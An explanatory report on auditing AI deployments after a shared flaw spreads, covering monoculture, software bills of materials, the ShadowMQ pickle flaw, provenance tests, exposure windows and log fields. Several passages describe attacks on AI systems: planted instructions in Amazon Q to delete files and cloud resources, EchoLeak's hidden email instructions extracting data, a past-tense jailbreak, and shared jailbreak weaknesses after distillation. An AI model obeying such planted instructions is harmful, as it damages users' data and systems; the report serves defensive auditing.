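# Auditing AI systems after a shared flaw has spread across many deployments

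## How one flaw reaches many AI systems, and what an audit must establish

An organisation such as a hospital or a bank usually builds its AI system on a model that another company trained. It reaches the model through that company's servers or runs it on common open-source software, and adds its own instructions and documents. A *deployment* is one such running system in one organisation, with its own model version, configuration, data and tools. The *provider* builds or hosts the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use for its own staff or customers. Because many deployers use the same few models and the same software, one defect, called a *shared flaw*, can be present in hundreds of deployments. It may be a programmer's mistake, or somebody may have planted it.

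People often discover a shared flaw weeks or months after it began causing problems. The provider may have fixed it by then, which prevents further problems but leaves open what happened in the meantime. An audit tries to work that out from the records and access that remain.

### The layers of a deployed system

The model is only one part of what a deployer runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, illustrates this with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An auditor can usefully divide a deployment into seven layers: model weights, serving software, system prompt, retrieved documents, tools, safeguards and logs. A flaw spreads from each layer by a somewhat different route.

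Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers often build a new model from an older one's weights, and the new model inherits the older one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Two related models from Meta's Llama family picked the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

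Serving software loads the weights and feeds requests to them. Flaws in this software usually spread through copied code. ShadowMQ, for example, is an unsafe way of handling messages that developers copied from one serving project into others.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that precedes every conversation. In July 2025 an attacker slipped similar instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the instructions were to delete local files and cloud resources. The attacker only had to change the public code repository, and Amazon's release process then included the planted text in every copy of version 1.84.0.

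Many systems also look up web pages or company files and place them in the model's input. A BBC reporter tested this route by publishing a blog post that falsely claimed he excelled at eating hot dogs. Futurism reported that within 24 hours Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Google's and OpenAI's products could pick up the same false claim without sharing code or a model because they drew on the same web.

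Tools are the programs that a model can call, or that connect it to the user's machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software shared by the Amazon Q plugins for four code editors. A malicious project folder could run commands once the user had agreed to trust the folder. A deployer using two of these plugins might well have thought of them as separate products.

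Safeguards are the filters and access rules around the model. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat processed emails labeled confidential even where customers had set a policy to prevent it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) attributes this to a code error that let through items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had written their rules correctly, but the error was in Microsoft's shared code for enforcing them, so no customer could have found it by checking its own settings.

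The last layer is logging. An *activity log* records a system's inputs, outputs, intermediate reasoning and tool calls, and deployers usually also keep records of administrators' actions. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents, failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. A logging flaw may not hurt anyone directly, but it removes evidence from every deployment at once, including evidence about flaws in the other layers.

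A contractor can spread a flaw too: a firm that tests models for several developers may repeat one misconfiguration at each of them.

### What the audit has to answer

The auditor first determines which deployments were exposed, and when. An *exposed deployment* is one where the flaw could have taken effect, whether or not it did, and its *exposure window* is the period when this was possible. Exposure windows differ between deployers because some install an update on the day it is released and others wait for months.

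The auditor next identifies each *affected event*, which is a request, session or decision in which the flaw took effect. Most flaws need a *trigger condition*, such as an input longer than a certain limit. The auditor then establishes the harm that followed, the cause, and who must be told. This order is a little artificial, because listing the exposed deployments requires some working idea of the cause, and a better idea may later force the auditor to redo the list.

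Deployers rely on notification of flaws to read their own records correctly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw that let Microsoft 365 Copilot users access files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft reportedly fixed it on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. A customer unaware of such a gap will take an empty log to mean that nobody opened the file.

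Public statements about incidents tend to conflate "exposed", "affected", "exploited" and "harmed", though each needs separate evidence. Suppose, for example, that a provider's model serves 400 deployments. On 1 March the provider releases a software update with an error that can put text from one user's session into the reply to another user when two very long inputs arrive in the same second. The provider repairs the error on 15 March. The update had been installed on 250 deployments, while the other 150 had stayed on the older version.

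| Status | Deployments | Requests | What the auditor needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed | 250 | 2,000,000 | Which version ran where, and on which dates |
| Affected | 90 | 1,500 | Input lengths and arrival times, ideally the replies themselves |
| Deliberately exploited | 3 | 200 | Signs of intent, such as one user padding input after input |
| Harmed | 31 | 60 | What the recipient did with the text, which no AI log contains |

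The exploited events and the harmful events are all among the 1,500 affected ones, but the two groups only partly overlap. In this example, 15 of the 200 deliberate attempts led to harm and the other 185 yielded nothing useful. The remaining 45 harmful events were accidents in which an ordinary user received a stranger's personal data and passed it on. A provider that tells all 250 deployers they "were affected" overstates the number of affected deployments almost threefold. If it counts only deliberate attacks, it misses three quarters of the harmful events.

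The same distinctions appear in real cases. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that when AWS inspected the text the attacker had planted in Amazon Q, it found a syntax error that stopped the code from running. An auditor who had only version numbers would have counted every installation of 1.84.0 as exposed, but the inspection showed that although they all carried the planted code, none could execute it. AWS still told customers to remove that version, along with any forked or derivative copies. The Copilot error did take effect. England's National Health Service (NHS) posted Microsoft's notice on its own support site, which suggests that the fault had reached it. According to TahawulTech, the NHS told the BBC that the contents of the emails stayed with the people who had written them and that no patient information was exposed. By that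 account, the NHS would count as affected but unharmed.

### What the auditor can reach

An auditor's level of access strongly affects how many of these questions they can answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can obtain. *White-box access* covers the model's weights and training data. *Grey-box access* covers the deployment's logs and configuration but nothing from inside the model, and *black-box access* covers only inputs and outputs.

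Their running example is a financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Each party's findings about the incident depend on its access to the system. The firm has grey-box access, meaning it can match up logs, prompts and retrieved documents and re-run the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The provider can look inside, so it can test whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator sees only the bad advice and has to infer the cause from behaviour, with much lower confidence.

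Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that real access is usually a patchwork. A shared flaw makes this almost certain, because hundreds of deployers each decide separately what to give the auditor. The provider also knows less than the term "white-box" suggests. It may have all of the model's weights and still not know what a deployer's tools did with the output.

Two neighbouring activities use many of the same methods. Testing before release asks what a system might do, and it can cover only the failures that somebody thought to try. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which users got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Live monitoring watches a running system for patterns that its designers already know to be suspicious. A shared flaw that comes to light late has, almost by definition, escaped both. Monitoring does leave behind much of the raw material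 for an audit, but its operators collect it to keep a service running. An auditor's findings may have to survive a challenge in court or before a regulator, so the auditor must also show where each record came from and that nobody has altered it. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this work forensics and keep "auditing" for checks before release. The wider sense of "audit" is also common.)

### The monoculture argument

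A more general worry is that reliance on common components, known as *algorithmic monoculture*, makes systems fail together. The term comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to general-purpose AI. A small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. They also point out that these models are used so widely that developers and regulators struggle to know which applications a model supports, a difficulty that auditors face from the start.

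*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), the best-known formal treatment, concludes that monoculture can do damage even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

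Consider the firm that hires second, and suppose for the moment that all rankings are equally accurate. Let σ be the ranking that the first firm used and π a fresh, independent one, and write π₁ and π₂ for the true worth of the people whom π places first and second. A second firm that also relies on σ gets its runner-up. If it relies on π instead, it gets π's favourite, unless the first firm has already hired that person. Its expected gain from independence works out as

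E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where the last factor is 1 if the two rankings disagree about the best candidate and 0 otherwise. The gain is positive whenever a ranking's first choice is, on average, better than its second even in cases of disagreement. Kleinberg and Raghavan then raise the accuracy of the common algorithm until it just makes up for this loss. At that point each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, yet the two hires together are worse than if both firms had kept their own evaluators. The proof needs one further condition, that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately.

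The theorem is about the average quality of ordinary decisions, so it is little help to an auditor investigating a bug. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) is more relevant because it calculates the probability of joint failure. If a training method errs on a given input with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate data all err on it with probability *q* to the power *k*. With an error rate of 10%, three such models all fail in one case in a thousand, while three copies of one model all fail in one case in ten. The paper also separates failures due to chance in the training process, which retraining on the same data can reduce, from failures due to the data, which it cannot. If a rare group of people is missing from a shared dataset, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person. An auditor who traces a flaw to the data must therefore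 also check other models trained on that data.

### The critics, and how far failures do coincide

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the case against monoculture is weaker than it looks. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They mainly dispute the charge that a common algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one under any system. For example, if two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates and share a ranking, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible orderings, or a third. If the firms use separate rankings, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orderings, which is also a third.

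Hedden and Raghavan concede more about the quality of decisions, though they doubt that the loss is large. Firms that can choose freely between shared and private rankings together get at least half the best achievable total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise proves a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. A monoculture could also pool many algorithms into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, such a pooled ranking beat both the separate algorithms and an ordinary shared one. They add that undesirable patterns are easier to trace and correct when there is only one algorithm.

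That last point also applies to audits, since a flaw in a shared component has one cause to find and one repair to make. The reply about exclusion does not apply, because it depends on scarcity. If one firm turns a candidate down, the job goes to someone else, but a leak at one hospital does nothing to prevent a leak at the next. Hedden and Raghavan limit their conclusions to settings that resemble hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

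They also object that the case for diversity assumes that decision-makers err independently, and that neither people nor algorithms do. Measurements support them on this point. Across the 71 models in their multiple-choice comparison, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An auditor's inventory based on providers' names would have listed these models as unrelated.

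Results on other tasks are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three providers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's replication of a classic experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. AI agents using 23 different models wrote the replication's 48 programs, which had substantial failures in common.

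Combining models' answers does not reliably help when the models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

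These results concern wrong answers on tests and do not give a rate at which security flaws or leaks coincide. A bug in shared software is present wherever the same version and settings are, and takes effect wherever the trigger condition occurs, but flaws in what models have learned have no such clean boundary. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to independence. They propose estimating independence from outputs alone, by measuring how well two models' responses to the same prompts compress together. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses were less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the association was modest, averaging −0.22. An auditor with black-box access could use the measure to decide which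 other models to examine, but could hardly use it to rule out the flaw in any of them.

The same overlap affects models used as audit tools. Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct when it made the same ones. If an auditor uses a second model to search the logs for bad outputs, that model may miss the errors it shares with the audited one.

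## Finding which deployments had the flaw, and when

Once an auditor has a rough idea of the cause, they next list the exposed deployments. Deployers' records of their components are the obvious place to start, but they miss models derived from a faulty one and software that contains a copy of the faulty code. The auditor has to look for those separately, and then use dated records to work out when each deployment was exposed.

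### Component records

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside other components. If every deployment has one, an auditor can search them all for a faulty component. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain. One newly added field is a component's *hash*, a short string computed from the contents of a file. Two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical, whatever their names and version labels. Under the guidance, SBOM authors should also mark what they do not know, because a blank could otherwise mean either that a component is absent or that nobody checked.

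An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) covers serving software well but can record little about a model's ancestry. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of additional elements for AI systems. They include the model's version, a hash of its weights, and its lineage, meaning any models that its producer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the working group considers an SBOM with these elements insufficient unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

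The bigger problem for an audit after the fact is that a bill of materials describes a single moment. The G7 timestamps give the most recent update to the system and the model, so a bill from June does not show what ran in March. The auditor needs the earlier versions, which the deployer may well have overwritten. A bill also shows only what was installed, so the auditor needs other evidence to prove what ran.

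If deployers kept no bills of materials, an auditor can try to reconstruct them from public information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, did this for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They ran an open-source generator on every model with more than 100 downloads, and the resulting bills averaged 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. Every bill had a name and a version, which is enough to look up a model already known to be faulty. Only 39% named a training dataset, so an auditor who traced a flaw to bad data could not use the bills to check the other 61% of models. Only 211 bills had a meaningful description of the model. Even a complete bill may be inaccurate, because the score only measures whether fields have content.

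### Why a version number does not settle exposure

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, had a flaw that could let an attacker run code on other machines in a cluster. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every release from 0.5.2 to 0.9.2. But the flaw works only if the deployment uses an older component called the V0 engine and also splits a model across several machines. V0 has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the maintainers do not expect the multi-machine arrangement to be common. A search by version would therefore return many deployments that were never exposed. The auditor cannot simply drop everything from 0.8.0 onwards either, because some deployers may have switched V0 back on.

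The official records disagree on which versions had the flaw. MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025) lists versions only up to 0.8.5.post1, while OSV also lists four 0.9 releases and gives 0.10.0 as the repaired version. Yet both entries include the maintainers' statement that they had decided not to fix the flaw. An auditor with deployments on a 0.9 release would have to read that release's code to determine whether it had the flaw.

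To determine which deployments were exposed and when, the auditor needs a configuration history, a dated record of which settings were on. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes efforts to include this kind of context in the bill of materials, since it often determines whether anyone can exploit a flaw.

Suppliers can already publish such judgements in a format called VEX. CISA (2022) defines its four statuses as "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". "Affected" means that the user should act, so it corresponds to *exposed*. A companion document from CISA (2022) lists five accepted reasons for "not affected", including that the program never executes the vulnerable code. That reason would fit a vLLM deployment on a single machine. CISA describes these reasons as assertions, and an auditor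 should check them against the configuration history.

### Copied code: the ShadowMQ case

The vLLM flaw is an instance of ShadowMQ, which the security company Oligo discovered and named. It involves two ordinary pieces of Python software, *pickle* and *ZeroMQ*. Pickle is a format for saving data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that a pickle file also contains instructions for rebuilding the data, which Python executes on loading. ZeroMQ passes messages between programs, and its Python version has a two-line convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it. This is harmless between programs that trust each other, but a stranger who can reach the connection can send a message that runs any code.

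Oligo Security's researchers came across the function in 2024 while examining Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, the company reported the flaw on 29 September, and Meta released a repaired version, 0.0.41, on 10 October. The flaw was only in Meta's default code for running models, so deployments that used another service for that step, such as AWS Bedrock, were not exposed, even though they ran the same version of Llama Stack.

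The researchers then scanned other serving programs and found nearly identical code in five of them. To learn why, they compared files and traced where each had come from. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular serving program, opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo Security also found that Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Project | Source of the code, where Oligo showed one | Repair |
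| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Llama Stack | – | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | – | V0 engine not repaired; safer V1 engine became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | – | May 2025: added a check that messages are authentic |
| Modular Max Server | vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | vLLM | Incomplete when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | – | None when Oligo published |

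Oligo's researchers first noticed the flaw in Meta's code, and they documented copying only among vLLM, SGLang and Max Server. This doesn't establish The Hacker News's claim that the flaw in Meta's code was the root cause of the others. The other teams may have picked the same convenient function on their own. Oligo points out that documentation rarely warned against it and that coding assistants such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, safe or not. If several teams did make the mistake independently, an auditor can't find every case by tracing copies of one file and has to search every serving program in use.

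An SBOM is little help with either search. It can record that one component largely derives from another, but a single copied file is usually too small to count as a component, so an SBOM for SGLang might not mention vLLM. Oligo, which sells a competing product, says tools that scan component lists miss this type of flaw. It is more reliable to search the source code for the dangerous combination of calls, then use each project's change history to find the first release that contained it.

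Oligo also searched the public internet for the recognisable greeting that ZeroMQ sends when another machine connects. It found thousands of open connections, some clearly on servers running AI models in production. The greeting shows that ZeroMQ is present, but not whether the program using it unpickles messages. The search also misses servers inside company networks and cannot show which connections were open six months earlier.

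The auditor should search for the flawed pattern as well as the original file, because the same mistake can recur elsewhere, as it did in SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC reported the same unsafe handling of messages in two other SGLang features, each exploitable only with that feature enabled. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) places one of them in versions 0.5.5 through 0.5.9, and version 0.5.10 fixed both. Four months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another instance, in a backup feature, for which no patch existed. The setting that permits pickle messages was still on by default. A deployer that used SGLang throughout could have several separate exposure windows for what is essentially one mistake.

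One of the March reports covers SGLang's script for replaying requests saved after a crash. The script also unpickled its input without checking it, so an auditor who ran it on a file prepared by an attacker would have run the attacker's code.

### Models that derive from a flawed model

When the flaw is in a model's weights, the auditor has to find the models derived from it, which may have new names and new owners. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on new examples, *quantisation* stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and *merging* combines the weights of two or more models. All three start from the flawed weights, so it is prudent to assume that the flaw survived until a test shows otherwise, although new training can overwrite a narrow fault and rounding can change a borderline response in either direction. *Distillation* trains a model on another's outputs, so it can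 pass on behaviour without passing on any weights. Knowing how the models are related mainly helps the auditor choose which ones to test, and in every case the auditor should try the input that triggers the flaw on the derived model itself.

If nobody recorded the family tree, a statistical test can help. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed one that needs only black-box access. The tester sends *T* short random prompts to the suspected parent *f* and the suspected child *g*, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation, and compares the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reply. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which the two agree:

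μ = (1/T) · Σⱼ 1{f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)}

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore also measures how often *g* agrees with a set of control models known not to be its ancestors. A z-test for two proportions then checks whether *g* agrees with *f* more often than with each control, by a larger margin than chance would explain. Suppose *g* agrees with *f* on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. With 100 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the test is inconclusive. With 1,000 prompts, chance is not a plausible explanation for the same gap. The tester declares *g* a descendant only if its agreement with *f* is significantly higher than its agreement with every control, and tightens the thresholds to keep the risk of a chance result across all the comparisons at or below 5%.

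Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with smaller models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parent–child pairs that the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real pairs. Using more prompts helped the test find more true descendants, but also made it report some models that were merely similar. When the test used only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported pairs in the more varied collection were real. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, as an auditor of a known flaw would, nearly all the reported pairs were real.

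The method suits an audit of many deployments because the tester can query the flawed model and the controls once and reuse their answers. Choosing prompts more cleverly also cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with no loss of accuracy. But if 100 deployments used descendants of the flawed model, a test that finds 85% of them would miss 15. The experiments also involved bare models whose owners were not trying to hide anything. A deployed system adds its own instructions and filters, which may change the first token of a reply, and an owner who wanted to disguise a model's origin could deliberately alter its outputs.

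### Weaknesses that students share

Whether distillation spreads weaknesses is the subject of Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They ask how many different attacks it takes to break most of a group of models. For a group of *M* models, *systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR) is

SAR = (1/M) · (the smallest number of inputs that together break at least a share 1 − δ of the models),

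where δ is the share that may survive. If one input breaks all eight models in a group, SAR is 1/8. If each model needs its own attack, or if no set of inputs breaks enough of them, SAR is 1. A low value means that the models have the same weak points, even if each is hard to break.

Finding the smallest set of inputs that together break every model is computationally infeasible in general, but a step-by-step search can estimate its size. The search looks for an input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats with the rest. The estimate can be too high but never too low. For eight models, it is at most about three times the true minimum if every step finds the best next input. Real searches miss some attacks, and no one can say in general how many.

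The main experiments used 100 harmful requests, with added text designed to make a model comply. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured two groups of language models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and after further fine-tuning on text from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group, with SAR in brackets.

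| Group | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 models | 3.26 (0.54) | 3.07 (0.51) | 1.73 (0.29) |
| 8 models | 5.41 (0.68) | 4.07 (0.51) | 3.82 (0.48) |

Part of the decline could be due to each model becoming easier to break. In a third group, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% during training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while SAR for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%. In an earlier experiment with 20 classifiers of handwritten digits, training on one teacher's labels also made the group easier to break jointly, without noticeably changing how easily each one broke.

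This is decent evidence that models with a common teacher come to share weaknesses, but it does not establish that a particular flaw passed from teacher to student. The language-model experiments compare each group with its own earlier state, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a shared teacher from that of further training. Still, an audit needs to test the flawed model's students as well as the models that inherited its weights, even if the students come from another company and have a different architecture.

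### Calculating the exposure window

A deployment is exposed on days when it runs a flawed version and any setting the flaw requires is on. The exposure window starts when the deployer installs the flawed version or turns the setting on, whichever is later. It ends when the deployer installs a repaired version or turns the setting off, whichever is earlier. If the deployer turns the setting back on before installing the repair, a new window starts.

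A deployment's window of exposure cannot start before the developer introduced the flaw, and releasing a repair does not end it until the deployer installs that repair. For example, a deployer that ran Llama Stack with Meta's default code from August 2024 and upgraded on 1 December remained exposed for 52 days after the repair came out. For the vLLM flaw, the window could also end when the deployer changed engines or moved to a single machine, neither of which appears in a list of versions. When a provider hosts the service, it may change the software for all its customers at once, and then only the provider has the dates.

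Records often don show exactly when a deployment was exposed to the flaw. The auditor should then calculate two periods, one when the deployment was certainly exposed and one when it may have been. Suppose that versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a serving program contain a flaw that takes effect only when a caching feature is on. One deployer's monthly backups contain version 1.9 on 1 February, 2.1 on 1 March and 2.5 on 1 April. Its configuration log shows that someone enabled caching on 10 February and left it on. This deployment was certainly exposed on 1 March, and may have been exposed at any time from 10 February to 1 April, about seven weeks. The auditor should search its logs for the whole seven weeks, but the evidence doesn't establish that the deployment was exposed for all of that time.

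### Sorting 400 deployments

Now suppose that 400 deployments use this serving program, and that the auditor has collected whatever version and configuration records exist.

| Version record | Caching record | Deployments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never a flawed version | Any | 110 | Not exposed |
| Flawed version | Off throughout | 70 | Not exposed |
| Flawed version | On at the same time | 90 | Exposed |
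| Flawed version | None | 80 | Unknown |
| None | Off throughout | 10 | Not exposed |
| None | On | 40 | Unknown |

Of the 400 deployments, 90 were exposed, 190 were not, and the status of the other 120 is unknown, so the true number exposed is between 90 and 210. An auditor who looked only at versions would have reported 240, more than the highest possible figure, and would still have missed any exposed deployments among the 40 with no version record.

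For deployments with no caching record, the program's default setting is a better guide than the average of the known cases, because deployers that keep no record of their settings probably never change them either. The auditor can look up the default in the program's documentation. Among the 160 deployments with a flawed version and a caching record, 90 (56%) had caching on. Applied to the 80 with no caching record, that rate suggests another 45. But if caching is on by default, nearly all 80 were exposed, and the total is between about 170 and 210. If it is off by default, hardly any were, and the total is between about 90 and 130.

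The unknowns add even more uncertainty to later steps. Suppose the auditor searches the logs of the 90 exposed deployments and finds affected events in 30 of them. The number of affected deployments could then be anything from 30, if none of the 120 unknowns was affected, to 150, if all of them were. That is a fivefold range, compared with a little over twofold for exposure. If the search had found no affected events, the result would have covered only the 90 deployments, and it would have been misleading to tell the deployers of the other 120 that there was "no evidence of impact". Those deployers should also be told about the flaw, with the status "under investigation". Some of them may find an old backup or a change request that shows whether they were exposed.

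## What must have been recorded before the flaw was known

Once auditors know which deployments were exposed, they can search those deployments' records for events in which the flaw took effect. But someone had to decide what to record before anyone knew which details would matter, and nobody can fill in a missing field later.

### The fields of a log entry

In the earlier example, a faulty update could put text from one user's session into another user's reply when two very long inputs arrived in the same second. Suppose one of the exposed deployments is a hospital's assistant for drafting discharge letters. The table shows one entry from its activity log, with the audit question each field helps to answer.

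| Field | Sample entry | Audit question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Received 9 March, 14:07:31.482 UTC; answered 14:07:49.105 | Was this inside the exposure window, and did another long input arrive in the same second? |
| Identifiers | Entry 58213, following 58212; session c41e; user 7f09 | Which requests belong together, and whom should the hospital contact? |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.1, hash 9ab3; serving software 3.2.0; settings file, hash 77d0; temperature 0.2; seed 1184 | Was the flawed version running, with the relevant settings on? |
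| Full assembled input | 118,204 tokens, stored in full | Was the trigger condition present? |
| Retrieved documents | Discharge guideline, version 14; ward notes as of 14:05 | Did a false or planted document cause the behaviour? |
| Reasoning trace | Provider's summary, 212 words | Which instructions and facts did the model appear to act on? |
| Tool calls and replies | Medication lookup; six items returned; no error | What did the system do outside the conversation, and what came back? |
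| Output | Full text of the draft letter, which mentions a biopsy result | What did the user receive? |
| Routing | European cluster, machine 17 | Which other requests did the same machine handle? |
| Safeguard decisions | Privacy filter, version 7: ran, score 0.12, passed; blocking on | Did each safeguard run, and what did it decide? |

The assembled input is everything the model received: the system prompt, the clinician's request, earlier messages and the retrieved text. Temperature and seed control the randomness in the model's replies, so an auditor needs both to re-run the request.

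An auditor might start by using the length and time to search for other very long inputs that reached machine 17 in the same second. The search finds one, from a different session. The biopsy result in the draft letter appears in that session's input, but not in this entry's assembled input or the medication lookup. This is strong evidence that the flaw took effect, and the identifiers show whose data leaked and who received it.

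The same search would be much weaker with less detail. If the log recorded times only to the minute, the auditor would have to consider roughly 60 times as many pairs of inputs. If the error can only mix up inputs on the same machine, and the service spreads its work evenly over 20 machines, about 19 of every 20 pairs would be false leads without the routing field. If the hospital had saved only what the clinician typed, the auditor could not measure the full input or rule out that the biopsy result came from the patient's own notes.

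### Records that explain the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) arrives at much the same list by starting from the possible causes of an incident. An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out tasks through tools such as a web browser. The paper draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include the training data, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in handling the task, such as overlooking crucial information; the term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

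They then match each kind of record to the causes it could reveal. User prompts and retrieved content help identify contextual factors, and a change log helps identify system factors. Reasoning traces, outputs and metadata such as timestamps can help with all three groups. Investigators also need the complete inputs to reconstruct the incident, so keeping only the more versatile records to save storage would not be enough.

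One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories do not show whether the model failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. The two failures could need different remedies. To find out which occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for Copilot's defences.

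Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's answers. Otherwise an investigator may see a bad reply without being able to tell which component let it through. Developers should also keep a change log for each new model version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods, and any changes to the scaffolding. For serious incidents, they should be ready to give investigators secure access to the model version involved, in the same environment.

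Tools need their own records, including the tool's version, what the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this is never recorded in the activity log. If an agent works from snapshots of a browser, its log may not show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Where a tool's documentation is public, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident, since the current page may describe a different version.

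They do not expect developers to publish all this. An incident report could contain redacted logs, and investigators could get the complete ones on request. They also acknowledge that, without regulation, the scheme depends on developers and deployers adopting it voluntarily.

### What one real agent left behind

OpenClaw is a popular open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, sends its prompts to a model the user chooses, and can handle email, files and messages. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what evidence it leaves on disk. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, carried out one action at a time, copied the disk after each, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. They sorted the evidence into five classes.

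| Class of evidence | What they recovered | What was missing or incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text or summaries from the provider; changes of model during a session | The full reasoning, where the provider withheld it |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions, persona files and backups of earlier settings | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
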